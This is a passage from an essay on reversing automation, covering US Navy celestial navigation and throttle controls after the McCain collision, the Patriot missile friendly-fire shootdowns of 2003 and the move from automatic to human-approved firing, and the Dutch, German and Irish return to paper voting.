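The Navy also had resources that many organizations would lack. The Naval Academy still had its sextants, and the US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for civilian ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation. One of its instructors shared materials with the Naval Academy. Without that help, the Navy might have had to rebuild the course from textbooks and retired officers. A private foundation that had tried to preserve the skill since the early 1980s closed in 2002 because, its founder said, "the old celestial navigators all passed away".

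The destroyer USS Benfold borrowed people as well as materials. In 2016 its commander, Justin Harts, challenged four Merchant Marine Academy students on board to work with the ship's quartermasters and navigate from Japan to Guam without GPS. Harts reports in *CELNAV US Merchant Marine Cadets Help Navy Knock Rust Off Sextants* that they came within five nautical miles of the GPS position on the first night and were never more than four miles off their planned track over 1,341 miles. Harts admits to having been too rusty to teach celestial navigation. The voyage is therefore good evidence that the method works on a modern warship, but weaker evidence that the Navy's own people could have used it alone.

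### Five days without electronics

In February 2022 the amphibious assault ship USS Essex sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego by the stars. O'Donnell and Chlaupek (2025), who ran the voyage, describe it in *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation*. Chlaupek, then named Stanton, was the ship's navigator, and O'Donnell teaches navigation at Newport. The bridge crew worked out every position by hand and plotted it on paper, without GPS, electronic charts or STELLA, the Navy's software for celestial calculations.

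The ship drifted five miles off its track on the first day and stayed within two miles of it after that. A navigator needs to see the stars and the horizon together, which is possible mainly at dusk and dawn, so the crew had to get used to going 12 hours overnight without a fix. Twice they went more than 15 hours because of cloud. A one-degree steering error, held for 12 hours at 16 knots, takes a ship more than three miles off course.

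Preparation had taken months. Stanton taught the junior officers and quartermasters before the ship deployed, then had them plot their position by the stars on two earlier ocean crossings and compare the results with GPS. During the voyage, sailors in another compartment tracked the ship on GPS with orders to intervene if it strayed ten miles, but they never had to, according to the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*.

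The effort would be hard to keep up. The two experts each spent about 18 hours a day on or near the bridge, and the hand calculations alone took three or four hours. A typical ship has no visiting instructor to share that work. O'Donnell and Chlaupek think most navigators could make a similar voyage if they used STELLA, which needs electricity but not GPS. That seems a more realistic fallback when GPS is jammed, and the all-paper method could be kept in reserve for a ship that has also lost its computers.

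But they also found that many students on the navigators' course had never done the celestial observations and calculations that a Navy manual has required every ship to complete daily since 2015. O'Donnell has asked more than 1,000 students, and fewer than half said they had done a set even once. Most admitted that it was the first part of the job they gave up when paperwork piled up. The poll was informal, and some of the students may have spent little time on a ship's navigation team, but they only needed to have done it once to answer yes. The Coast Guard had a similar problem, according to a 2017 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, which complained that officers on watch rarely used most of its sextants.

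### What the Navy requires now

By mid-2026 the Navy had lengthened its navigators' course in Newport from five weeks to seven, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. Students start with paper and sextants, then move on to electronic systems. The commander of the Navy's surface forces has also ordered every ship that crosses open ocean to practise celestial navigation on the way. The Navy lists fixing a ship's position from morning or evening stars among the core tasks of a quartermaster at pay grade E4, a fairly junior rank.

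These are much more serious measures than three hours of slides, but their effect on competence is less clear. The course's pass rate among enlisted students is 17% higher than before, but that measures results in school. O'Donnell says graduates boast of sailing 3,000 miles without GPS, and the destroyer USS Porter crossed the Atlantic in a similar way in 2023. There are no published figures on how many ships have done this or how accurately they navigated.

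The order to practise on ocean crossings could end up like the daily requirement of 2015 unless somebody checks that crews follow it. O'Donnell and Chlaupek suggest an easy check, in which the navigator hands in the previous day's completed worksheet with the noon report to the captain. It would be better still to record how far each celestial fix was from the GPS position. Ships already have both numbers, and a captain could see within a week whether the navigation team was any good.

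The Navy is also working on ways to navigate without GPS that require no human skill. Seapower Magazine's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (October 2026) reports the Navy's announcement that an uncrewed aircraft had navigated and landed on ships with neither GPS nor a pilot in control. If similar systems become cheap and reliable on ships, commanders will find it harder to justify the hours spent with a sextant. But an automatic backup that works when GPS is jammed doesn't help a ship that has lost power, which is the situation that frightened Reardon.

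### How the McCain's crew lost track of the controls

Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. The helmsman was controlling both the rudder and the engines from a touch-screen console. The captain ordered a second sailor to control the engines from the lee helm, the station next to the helmsman's.

While moving the engine controls to another station, someone accidentally moved the steering as well. The helmsman found that the wheel had no effect and reported a loss of steering. The NTSB explains in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that the steering was working throughout, but was controlled from a station where nobody was using it to hold the ship's course.

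The ship needed some right rudder to keep going straight. Nobody was applying it, so the ship began to turn left, towards the tanker. The captain's team then gave an order to slow down. The throttles for the two propellers were not linked, or "ganged", and the lee helmsman slowed only the left one. The right propeller kept pushing, which tightened the turn. Nobody on the bridge was watching the lee helmsman, so nobody noticed. Sailors at a backup steering position in the stern then briefly turned the rudder the wrong way, which delayed the recovery. The collision killed 10 of the destroyer's crew and injured 48. The NTSB put the damage to the ship at more than $100 million, and the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* later estimated the total at more than $223 million.

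The accident provides evidence both for and against manual control. The crew had put the steering in "backup manual" mode, which was still part of the computerised system but lacked a safeguard against accidentally moving the steering to another station. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system stay in their computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. The ship also had an emergency button that returned steering to manual control. Pressing it when the steering seemed to fail would probably have prevented the collision, according to the board's findings, reprinted in PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision*.

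No one pressed it. The U.S. Navy concluded that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and the second-in-command, had been properly trained to use the console when steering failed. The written procedures did not explain how to transfer control between stations, and several crew members were badly short of sleep. The NTSB named the Navy's poor oversight of training and procedures as the probable cause. It also found that the touch screens' design had made the crew's mistakes more likely.

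### Asking for the levers back

After the collision, Naval Sea Systems Command, which builds and maintains the Navy's ships, surveyed crews about their bridges. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding programmes, said the most common answer was "just give us the throttles that we can use". He blamed an attitude of adding technology because it was possible. The Navy had no specification for bridge design, so shipbuilders had a good deal of freedom. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports that sailors "overwhelmingly" preferred mechanical controls, but gives no numbers. This preference doesn't show that crews made fewer errors with mechanical controls, although the collision is evidence in their favour.

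In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would fit throttle levers to every destroyer of the McCain's class that had touch-screen throttles. Before the 2017 accidents it had been planning to phase out the remaining analogue controls. Galinis said the levers would come as a kit that the command's engineers could install without waiting for a major overhaul. USS Ramage was to be the first ship refitted, in summer 2020, and USS Ted Stevens was to be the first new destroyer built with levers.

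When two throttle levers are set differently, anyone on the bridge can see that one is ahead of the other. A sailor can also lock them together. In Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*, a Navy spokeswoman explains that the levers would complement the touch-screen system. TechSpot incorrectly reported that mechanical controls would replace it. Sailors already chose the ship's speed, and the levers gave them a better way to enter it into the same computers, so the Navy changed the interface but kept computer control.

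The levers would not have prevented the first mistake on the McCain either, because it involved the steering. They might have prevented the second, which made the turn worse. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy, none of them specifically for levers. One was for better design standards, and most of the rest concerned procedures, training and sleep. The board wanted helmsmen to demonstrate that they could perform every function of the console, including transfers between stations, whereas the Academy's three-hour requirement was to attend a course.

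Installing the throttle kits was slow. Sullivan (2023), in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering & Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*, describes crews from USS Mitscher and USS Mahan practising on the new throttles at a Navy laboratory in Philadelphia in November 2022. In a second article with almost the same title, Sullivan (2023) reports that the crew of USS Fitzgerald, a destroyer in another fatal collision in 2017, trained there in May 2023 for a new bridge system that they would not receive until the following year. The Navy's announcements don't give the number of ships converted or the cost, so it is hard to say whether the programme was cheap or how close it is to completion.

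Even so, the Navy's approach is worth copying. It asked the people who used the equipment what was wrong with it, and designed a change that did not require rebuilding the bridge. Naval Sea Systems Command reviewed progress on the post-collision recommendations every month and reported it to the vice chief of naval operations, the Navy's second most senior officer, so a delay would at least have been visible to someone with the power to act on it. Celestial navigation also had the backing of the Navy's top officer, but ships could skip the daily practice for years with apparently little consequence. Hardware is also easier to restore than skill, because a lever works whether or not the crew has practised recently.

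The Navy has continued to change its bridge computers. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) reports that it is installing its own new steering and propulsion software on destroyers, beginning with USS Delbert D. Black. The ship's crew first trained on the software in a mock-up of a destroyer's bridge, where instructors can simulate faults and failures.

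## Patriot and the limits of switching a weapon to manual

The Navy's throttle levers gave sailors a better way to pass orders to a computer. The US Army had to decide whether Patriot, its main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, should fire without an order. In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British jet. While the war was still under way, commanders took back part of the decision to fire, but Patriot shot down a second friendly jet under the new arrangement.

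The Army's inquiry reports are classified, and much of the public evidence comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems. Hawley is not a neutral witness, having warned the Army about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992 and later worked on the remedies, but other official bodies reached similar conclusions.

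### Two modes

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, launchers and a control station, which in 2003 was a van with two people inside. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and the computer uses their height, speed and path to classify them as friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft or one of several kinds of missile. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries.

In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats but fires only when an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, but has few other ways to influence what the computer does in automatic mode.

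Switching a Patriot from automatic to semi-automatic only partly reverses the automation. It returns the final decision to a person, who still sees the target as the computer has classified it. Metro's drivers had a similar problem with the track circuits after 2009. A Patriot operator can do better than the computer only with another source of information, such as a radar plane tracking friendly aircraft, and enough time to use it.

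### How automatic became the default

Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system the US deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and in a nuclear war the Army would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where there are many more objects and they are harder to tell apart.

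Hawley worked on studies of Patriot before the Army fielded it in 1984. Some officers wanted automatic to be the normal mode, but the studies suggested the software was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use automatic mode. The designers had included it because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

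From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for semi-automatic mode. When Iraq fired Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic. There were anecdotal reports that Patriot almost fired on friendly aircraft, but it didn't shoot any down, and the Army was very pleased with the system after the war.

The Army may have had little reason to be confident in Patriot. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that President George H. W. Bush said Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but that a congressional investigation put the figure at no more than four of 47. A low hit rate doesn't show that the computer confused aircraft with missiles. The near misses were a better warning of that, but the Army did not act on them.

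The Army staffed Patriot with less experienced crews and gave them less training. Its own tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that this information never reached the crews' training or procedures. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Units learned to trust the system "without question".

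*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) points out that by 2002 an Army manual had made automatic the default mode. The manual's stated reason was that crews have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile. That is true, but the same crews also had to avoid shooting down aircraft, and the original reason for keeping automatic mode off still applied.

### The Tornado

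The computer classified the British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed the Patriot crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they had less than ten seconds to decide. The Tornado's two crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died.

The crew had little other information to rely on. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the electronic system for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly" during the war. The board also wrote that a battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone", and Patriot batteries had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft.

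It isn't entirely clear which mode the battery was in. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target. They presumably mean the Tornado, because the batteries involved in the second shootdown were in automatic, but Hawley doesn't give the mode. If the battery was in semi-automatic, then human confirmation, the safeguard that reversal would have restored, was already in place and did not work. An operator with a few seconds, no independent information and training to trust the software will probably approve whatever it recommends.

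### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer stayed in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot. The measure needed no new software and presumably appealed to commanders who still expected ballistic missile attacks and wanted automatic mode quickly available.

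In early April, radar interference created a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, told MIT Technology Review that Patriot batteries may have been picking up each other's radar signals. The US and its allies had deployed 62 batteries, and another analyst, John Pike, said the Army had never planned to operate so many so close together.

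The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare to fire. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a target, so the first available launcher fired. As a Patriot missile of this type nears its target, it switches to its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile, but the seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F-18, and the pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

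In semi-automatic mode, a crew can ready a launcher and then decide separately whether to fire. With the launcher on standby and the computer in automatic, readying the launcher also gave permission to fire. The name of the command to ready the launcher didn't suggest this, and the director gave the command from a headquarters away from the batteries. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

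Standby was still no worse than the arrangement it replaced. With ready launchers in automatic mode, the computer would have fired at the false track without an order. Standby gave the director some time to examine the track, but the director didn't know this was the last chance to examine it.

Semi-automatic mode might have saved the F-18, because the director had not yet decided to fire. But a crew that trusted the computer might have approved the shot anyway. An Army board found that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended reprimanding the director. Hawley calls this hindsight and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. A reprimand would also have left the confusing arrangement in place.

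The Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, went further. It withdrew their authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission, so in Hawley's view the new rule took Patriot "out of the fight". The Air Force had in effect used a stop control without a fallback. Patriot didn't fire again during the invasion, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to intercept.

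US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The sample is very small, and the rate is a poor guide to how often Patriot would make the same mistake in a war with more missiles or fewer aircraft.

### What the Army changed

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Bainbridge had described the same problem in 1983. The laboratory's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry files, interviewing people and watching crews train. It recommended that the Army give operators effective control over firing and reconsider how much expertise they need. The Defense Science Board independently called for more of a "man-in-the-loop"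 approach and for training that included surprises.

After the shootdowns, some units kept putting their launchers on standby. The Army replaced this improvised method with a feature called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Weapon Safe also prevents automatic firing, but it requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement, a separate decision that the standby method lacked.

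The Army also changed who takes part in the decision. It had concluded that two people in a van could no longer manage the job, and in 2006 it tested a larger Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, modelled on the combat information centres of Navy cruisers. A larger group can gather more information but can take longer to agree, so the Army had to find out whether the centre was both more accurate and fast enough.

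Training now included situations like those of 2003, and instructors taught crews how to question the computer's classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system can be wrong.

### Whether the changes lasted

The 2006 test was an early check on the reforms, covering the Fire Coordination Center and new software meant to correct the faults that had appeared in Iraq. Hawley reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had finished their scheduled training before the test but had not reached the required standard, and the testers rewrote some events to work around the crews' weaknesses. It is therefore hard to tell how much the software was to blame, though crews in a real war would have had the same training.

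The request to release the new software mostly did not address these problems. If a test finds a fault in Army equipment, the programme manager has to produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator checks progress. The evaluator decided that it had no power to require such a plan from the commands responsible for training. The Army could therefore add Weapon Safe and still leave its operators without enough skill to use it well. The Navy had a similar difficulty with throttles and sextants.

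Hawley's team also tried to fix the training. It worked with the Army's air defence school to build a demonstration course based on deliberate practice, in which expert instructors take crews through exercises designed to develop their judgement. The demonstration went well. Units gained access to the training equipment, but Armed Forces Journal reports little follow-up on the teaching method, which the team thought mattered most. Patriot operators also need several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army kept moving people to other jobs, and many did not stay long enough.

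Six years later, Hawley (2017) found that the Army still had not lengthened training substantially. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. The law had long required "positive human control" of such systems, much as the later US directive on autonomous weapons does, but in practice this could mean little more than "having a warm body" at the console.

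There are no published error rates to check this account against, but Army evaluators found in 2006 that the new software required more skill than Army training provided. The Pentagon's director of operational testing reached the same conclusion after a later test.

A more recent friendly-fire incident may not have involved Patriot. On 2 March 2026 Kuwait, which also owns Patriot batteries, shot down three American F-15Es. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", but people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a Kuwaiti fighter jet.

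### The same machine in the Navy

The Navy's cruisers and destroyers use the Aegis system, which also finds targets by radar and can fire missiles by itself. Kahn and colleagues match its settings to Patriot's.

| Division of work | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each object | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies objects | Automatic identification | Identification doctrines |
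| The computer selects threats and a person fires | Semi-automatic engagement | Auto SM |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Automatic engagement | Auto-Special |

The Navy used these settings differently. Several trained sailors take part in identifying an object, and the Navy warned them in a 1991 training manual that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty, whereas the Army taught Patriot crews to trust the system. But the Navy also instructed sailors in the manual to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if it did not send the correct reply and time was short.

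Human judgement did not protect Iran Air Flight 655. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down the airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew overrode that information or failed to take it in, and reported a descending military aircraft.

The Navy then spent more than ten years studying how crews make decisions. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) summarises its conclusions. Crews need to know what is happening around the ship to make good decisions, and barely competent operators cannot keep track of that however good their displays are. Training also has to cover ambiguous situations, and crews need to practise as teams.

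In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. The ship's crew had mistaken one of the jets for an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft and the data link between ships and jets had been unreliable for weeks. The ship's crew believed that both were working and that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The officer in charge of the watch did not order a ceasefire until almost five minutes after the first report of the shooting.

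The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training among the causes. The Gettysburg and the Truman had spent nearly 60% of their time at sea apart, and one official complained that a group exercise had lasted only two days. The Navy's research after the Vincennes had identified the need for team training, but this strike group still did not get enough of it.

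Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to show that an organization's rules and training affect how far people rely on a machine. The two systems are good evidence for that because their settings are so similar, but they are much weaker evidence that the Navy's approach is safer. Aegis ships have killed far more people by mistake than Patriot has, though almost all of them died in one incident before the Navy reformed its training. Nobody has published comparable figures for how often each system fires or how many friendly aircraft fly near it. A cruiser's combat centre also has more people and more sources of information than two soldiers in a van, so any difference in results might come from staffing and equipment rather than the Navy's preference for human decisions.

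### When there is no time to decide

Even a well-trained crew with good information would be too slow for some tasks. Hawley thinks intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to control each step. If many missiles arrive together, operators who insist on checking every shot may let some through. Hawley therefore does not want to remove automatic mode, despite the criticism of how the Army used it.

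Commanders therefore have to decide in advance when to allow automatic firing. They have minutes or hours to do this and can consider things a crew cannot check in ten seconds, such as whether an attack is likely, where friendly aircraft will be flying and whether the identification equipment works. Under heavy missile attack, automatic mode may be safer even with friendly aircraft nearby, because one missile that gets through could kill many more people than the two shootdowns of 2003 did. If few missiles are expected, a crew can keep Weapon Safe on and accept that it may respond too late to a surprise attack.

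A rule that allows automatic firing only against ballistic missiles, and requires a person's approval for everything else, depends on the computer to recognise a ballistic missile. The batteries that shot down the F-18 were already in a mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer classified interference as one. Commanders can reduce this risk beforehand by spacing out batteries whose radars interfere with each other, and by switching automatic mode off when they know the classification is unreliable.

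The Defense Science Board thought the Army's largely automatic approach suited a heavy missile attack, but Patriot shot down only eight or nine Iraqi missiles in the whole 2003 campaign. The US deployed 40 batteries, so most of them must have had few or no missiles to shoot at. Commanders had reason to reconsider automatic mode after the Tornado shootdown, but they kept the system in that mode and put the launchers on standby.

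## Elections that went back to paper

Dutch and German towns had to give up their voting machines because ministers and judges withdrew permission to use them, whereas Army commanders could decide for themselves how much of Patriot's firing decision to return to people. The Netherlands and Germany have counted votes by hand ever since. Ireland scrapped its machines before using them nationwide. Most American states went back to paper ballots but kept machines to count them.

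A paperless voting machine stores each vote in its memory and adds up the votes when the polls close. It keeps no separate record of the votes, so a recount only prints the same total again.

### The Netherlands, 2006 to 2008

In March 2006, 97.7% of Dutch municipalities used voting machines, according to *Voting with confidence* (2007), the report of the Election Process Advisory Commission, which the government had asked to review how the country votes. Amsterdam had kept pencils and paper until that month (NDI, *Netherlands*, 2013). Most other municipalities used machines from the Dutch company Nedap.

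That summer Rop Gonggrijp, an internet entrepreneur, helped start a campaign group called "We don't trust voting computers", which got hold of some Nedap machines and took them apart. *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* (Jacobs and Pieters, 2009) describes what the group found. Anyone who swapped the program chips could make a machine credit one party's votes to another, and a person nearby could learn how someone was voting by picking up radio signals from the display. The group also made a machine play chess to show that it was an ordinary computer. The campaigners showed all this on national television on 4 October 2006, seven weeks before a general election.

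The minister responsible had the chips replaced and the machines sealed, and asked the intelligence service to study the radio signals. The service found that the problem was much worse in a rival touch-screen machine, where an eavesdropper outside the polling station might be able to reconstruct the whole screen. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended approval of the touch-screen machines. The suspension affected about 10% of voters, including those in Amsterdam. Some districts borrowed spare Nedap machines and others voted on paper.

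The Netherlands stopped using Nedap voting machines less than a year later. On 27 September 2007 the commission reported that voters could not verify the machines' results, and the government said it would withdraw the rules for approving them. On 1 October a district court revoked the approval of every Nedap machine, in a case the campaigners had brought in March, according to EDRi's *Electronic voting machines eliminated in the Netherlands* (2007). The Register (2007) reported that Utrecht was due to choose a mayor using paper ballots the following week.

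The Dutch government had meant hand counting to be temporary. The commission had recommended a machine that prints the voter's choice on a ballot, which the voter checks and puts in a box for a separate machine to count. But engineers had to shield the printer so that it didn't leak radio signals, and their prototype weighed almost 100 kg. Testing thousands of these printers one by one looked unworkable. Ordinary Dutch ballots couldn't be scanned either, because they list so many candidates that they don't fit in a standard scanner. In May 2008 the government settled on paper. Parliament rejected its last proposal, to have poll workers key the paper votes into a machine, so the votes had to be counted entirely by hand.

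A new Nedap machine cost about €5,000, so buying one for each of the country's 9,000 polling stations would have cost about €45 million. The commission estimated that the hardware for its own proposal would cost about €61 million, excluding shielding and custom software. The return to paper avoided that expense.

### The German court's reasoning

About two million Germans voted on Nedap machines in the federal election of September 2005. Two citizens challenged the result in parliament, which hears such complaints first. Parliament rejected their complaints in December 2006, and they went to the Federal Constitutional Court, the country's highest court. The court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) found no sign that any machine had miscounted. The judges focused on whether an ordinary citizen could have detected a miscount.

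The court based its argument on the constitution's commitments to democracy, a republic and the rule of law. An election transfers the people's power to a parliament, and people have good reason to trust that transfer only if they can check it. In a republic, elections belong to all citizens, so citizens must be able to check them themselves instead of relying on officials to do it. The rule of law requires the state to act where people can see it. The court concluded that every essential step of an election must be open to public examination, unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception. When an election uses voting machines, citizens must be able to check those steps "reliably and without special expert knowledge".

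The Nedap machines failed this test. The display showed voters that the machine had registered a vote, but not what it had stored. Officials could compare the number of votes with the number of people who had voted, which would reveal a missing vote but not one the machine had moved to another party.

The interior ministry relied on official tests of a sample machine and on security measures such as seals and guarded storage. The court held that these could not replace a check by citizens. Publishing the source code would not have been enough either, since only specialists can evaluate it, and they do so long before election day. The judges also thought software made public checking more important, because one altered program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas rigging a paper election takes a lot of effort and the culprits are likely to be caught.

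The court then found nothing that justified an exception. Machines prevent some spoiled ballots and counting mistakes, but machines that also produce a paper record can do the same. Secrecy protects only the marking of the ballot, so it didn't justify an exception for the count. Speed didn't justify one either, because the constitution doesn't require a result on election night and hand counts usually produced a preliminary one within hours.

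Anyone may watch the count at any polling station, so a cheat can't know in advance which counts will go unwatched, even though few citizens attend one and those who do see only one station. The standard works because nearly everyone can count. It would be hard to apply to the Washington Metro, where no passenger could check a track circuit.

The judgment struck down the ordinance under which the ministry had approved voting machines and ruled out the models used in 2005, but it allowed scanners and machines that print a record the voter can check. The 2005 result stood. The ruling came three and a half years after that election and left towns six months to prepare for the next one, in September 2009. Six months was enough because most of Germany had never stopped counting by hand. Towns had bought the machines themselves, so they presumably bore the loss. Parliament could have authorised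 machines with a paper record since then, but federal elections still use paper ballots and hand counts.

### Ireland's unused machines

Ireland tried out Nedap voting machines in 2002 and then bought enough for the whole country. An independent commission's findings in December 2004 led the government to order more tests, and in July 2006 the commission advised against using the system until the hardware and software had been changed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pencils, not pixels* quotes the prime minister, Bertie Ahern, warning that year that Ireland would be a laughing stock "with our stupid oul pencils". The machines had already been in storage for years. The government cancelled the project in April 2009.

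Ireland had spent €54.4 million on electronic voting by May 2009, according to *Termination of Major ICT Projects*, a report by the Comptroller and Auditor General. The machines accounted for €41 million of this, and storing them had cost about €3 million. Local officials had signed storage leases, one of which ran until 2029. The government had considered adding a paper record, but it rejected every option for continuing the project because of the extra cost. In 2012 it sold all 7,500 machines to a recycling company for €70,267, or about €9 each, according to The Irish Times' *Controversial €55m e-voting machines to be scrapped*.

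Ireland is a weak test of whether people can take back automated work, because its election staff had never stopped counting by hand. It is better evidence of how long a government can keep an expensive purchase. Some interest in electronic voting remains. The Irish Times' *Lowering voting age and electronic voting on Electoral Commission's research agenda* (2024) reported that the country's new electoral commission had listed electronic voting and counting as possible research topics for 2026.

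### Why hand counting was easy to bring back

The Netherlands is the best test of a return to paper because almost the whole country had stopped counting votes by hand. Poll workers now sort the ballots by party and candidate, count each pile and write down the totals. A volunteer can learn this from a short briefing, whereas a Patriot missile operator needs several years to become competent. In October 2025, Dutch towns ran a snap election with more than 100,000 volunteers in over 10,000 polling stations. The Dutch electoral council, Kiesraad, judged the result reliable in its *Evaluatieadvies Tweede Kamerverkiezing 2025* (2026).

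Dutch elections take place about once a year, so a town needs vote counters for only a night or a few days each time. Metro, by contrast, would have to pay reserve drivers all year. Counting mistakes are also easy to correct, because the ballots are still there and a second team can recount them.

Competition didn't prevent the return to paper either. A company that gives up automation may lose customers to a rival that keeps it, but a town that counts slowly doesn't lose voters to a faster one. The rulings also applied to every town at once. Dutch towns liked their machines, which needed fewer staff, and probably few would have given them up on their own.

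Hand counting still takes effort to maintain. Kiesraad found no complete training programme for poll workers, only private courses of varying quality. Elections cost Dutch towns an average of €7.79 per eligible voter, about 79% more than 11 years earlier after adjusting for inflation, according to *Kostenonderzoek verkiezingen 2023 en 2024* (2025). Hand counting accounts for only part of this cost, as payments to volunteers make up 17% of the total.

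### Speed, errors and disabled voters

Hand counting is slow, especially in Ireland, where voters rank the candidates and staff count the same ballots several times. Filling Ireland's 14 seats in the European Parliament took six days in June 2024. Westmeath Independent's *Harris defends State's electoral system as 'valued and transparent'* reports that the prime minister, Simon Harris, defended the system by saying the country valued the transparency of pencil and paper. The delay was a nuisance, but it didn't hold up the new parliament, which didn't meet until July. Delay matters more if people use the time to spread doubts about the result, which is a risk in a close election.

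People also make mistakes when they count. The Dutch commission called hand counting error-prone in 2007, and estimated that 0.3% to 0.4% of paper votes were invalid or blank. Since 2023 Dutch officials have had to check the totals, and recount where necessary, before the result becomes final. Kiesraad reports that they corrected very few errors among the 10.6 million votes cast in 2025. The checks that led to the most corrections nearly always moved votes between candidates of the same party, which doesn't change how many seats each party wins. These figures include only the errors that somebody caught, but a large error would probably have been noticed. Some people took the corrections as evidence that the election was unreliable.

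The objection about disabled voters is harder to answer, because a blind person can't read an ordinary paper ballot. In 2006 eleven Dutch towns had machines with audio that let blind people vote alone. A printer with audio could let them do the same with hand-counted paper ballots, but the Netherlands lost the audio machines along with the rest. However, the commission found that some elderly and physically disabled people had more trouble with machines than with paper.

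The Dutch interior ministry's progress report *Stand van zaken Verkiezingsagenda 2030* (2026) describes two remedies that officials are now working on. One is a template that fits over a new, smaller ballot and guides people who can't see it. The other is a bill to let any voter who asks get help from a poll worker in the booth, which parliament was due to vote on in July 2026. The template preserves secrecy, but a voter who gets help has to tell the poll worker how they want to vote. In Ireland, RTÉ's *Review finds 97% of polling stations accessible for electors with disability* reports a large improvement since 2024, but the 97% covers access to the building, not whether people can mark the ballot by themselves.

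### Machine counting with a paper record

Some of these objections disappear if machines count the votes and people keep the means to check them.

| Method | Where the vote is recorded | Who counts first | How people can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperless machine | Memory | Machine | No independent check |
| Machine with a paper trail | Memory and a printed slip | Machine | Count the slips by hand |
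| Ballot printer and separate counter | Printed ballot | Machine | Count the ballots by hand |
| Hand-marked ballot and scanner | Marked ballot | Machine | Count the ballots by hand |
| Full hand counting | Marked ballot | People | Count the ballots again |

The Dutch commission preferred a ballot printer to a paper trail because a paper trail creates two records of each vote. If the records disagree, someone has to decide which is right. Jacobs and Pieters argue that a paper trail makes little sense unless the law settles this in advance.

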